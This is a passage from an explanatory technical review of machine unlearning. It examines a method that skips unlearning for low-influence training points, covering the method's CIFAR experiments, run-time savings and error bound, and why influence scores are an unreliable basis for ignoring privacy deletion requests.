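Qiao and colleagues state that they do not aim to forget particular examples, so they consider changes to the last layer sufficient. They contrast this with privacy requests, which require removing an example's influence from the whole model. By that standard, neither IMU's change to the last layer nor halving a record's weight is enough to fulfil a deletion request.

### Skipping points with low influence

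*When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes skipping unlearning for the least influential points. A developer scores the influence of every training point in advance and marks a chosen percentage with the lowest influence. When a deletion request arrives, the developer drops the marked points from both the forget set and the retain set, then runs any unlearning method on the remaining points.

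To see whether such points exist, Kleiman and colleagues retrained models without the lowest-scoring points and tested them on those points. With the best scoring method, they could leave out about 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with little loss of accuracy on those images, and about 8,000 questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. In CIFAR-10, the low-scoring images were mostly planes, cars, ships and trucks, which probably look more alike within each class than cats or deer do. CIFAR-100 has fewer images per class, so fewer of its images have good substitutes, and accuracy fell after fewer removals.

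They then added the filter to the top three entries from a 2023 unlearning competition. The filter cut run time by up to about 50% with little change in accuracy, and they report comparable results on membership inference tests. The largest savings required trimming both sets. Trimming only the forget set cut run time by an average of 14% for deleting CIFAR-10 classes (from 144.5 to 124.3 seconds) and 3.5% for deleting CIFAR-100 subclasses.

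These figures exclude the time to compute the scores. The slowest method, which estimates each training point's effect on test images, took 25,537 seconds (about seven hours) for CIFAR-10 on one high-end graphics processor. At a saving of 20 seconds per request, it would take about 1,260 requests to recover that time. Another score, based on the length of each point's gradient early in training, adds almost no computation, but the developer must have recorded the gradients while training the model.

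Kleiman and colleagues justify estimated scores with an error bound. When a sufficiently small forget set $S$ leaves a training set of $n$ points, the difference between the actual and the estimated change in average test loss is at most

$$C\left(\frac{|S|}{n}\right)^2$$

for some constant $C$. The square arises because the influence function treats the rate at which the loss changes as constant while the points lose weight. Removing a small share of the data changes this rate by an amount roughly proportional to the share, and the error builds up over a change in weight that is also proportional to the share. Deleting 2% of the data instead of 1% therefore roughly doubles the typical effect but quadruples the bound on the error.

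The proof requires a strictly convex loss whose curvature stays well above zero in every direction, and deep networks don't meet these conditions. $C$ can also be very large where curvature is low. Kleiman and colleagues accept that the approximation's accuracy in any given application is an empirical question.

Even for convex models, the error can exceed the estimated effect of the skipped points. The error bound is small compared with the effect of a typical forget set, but this method deliberately skips points whose estimated effects are unusually small. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the skipped points make up 1% of the data, so the error can be as large as 0.0001. If their combined estimated effect is only 0.00001, the true effect could be eleven times as large. A change of 0.0001 in average loss is still tiny, but over 10,000 test images it is enough for the probability the model gives one image's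 correct label to fall by a factor of 2.7 while nothing else changes.

### Can a developer ignore a deletion request?

Skipping is sound in principle, because a record with no effect on the model needs no untraining. But it is hard to establish that a particular record has so little effect.

A low average effect on test data doesn't establish that unlearning can skip a record. A record that contains someone's phone number may have no effect on any test prediction, even though the model can complete the number. A point can also score zero because it raises the loss on some test examples and lowers it equally on others. A privacy filter should therefore start from a record's effect on the model's prediction for that same record. Kleiman and colleagues found that this self-influence was better than test influence at identifying points that a model could predict without having seen them. In their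 main unlearning experiments, however, they ranked points by their effect on a random sample of test images.

Self-influence can also mislead when one person has several similar records. If someone asks a developer to delete 20 nearly identical photographs, the filter might skip all of them, even though a model retrained without any of the 20 might no longer recognise the person. The developer would need to estimate the effect of deleting all 20 together.

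Influence scores also vary with the training seed, so a record near the cut-off in one run could be well above it in another. The developer would need evidence about each skipped record, such as a separate membership test. Differential privacy is a stronger reason to do nothing than a low influence score, which is only an estimate. Whatever the developer does with the model, they must delete the record from the database, or the next training run will use it again.

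Developers could probably get much of the time saving without ignoring anyone's deletion request. Kleiman and colleagues attribute the smaller savings in their class experiments to trimming only the forget set, which suggests that much of the 50% saving comes from trimming the retain set. A developer could skip low-influence points in that set and still unlearn every record someone has asked to delete. A wrong influence score would then lower accuracy somewhat on the retained data, but it would not leave any of those records in the model.
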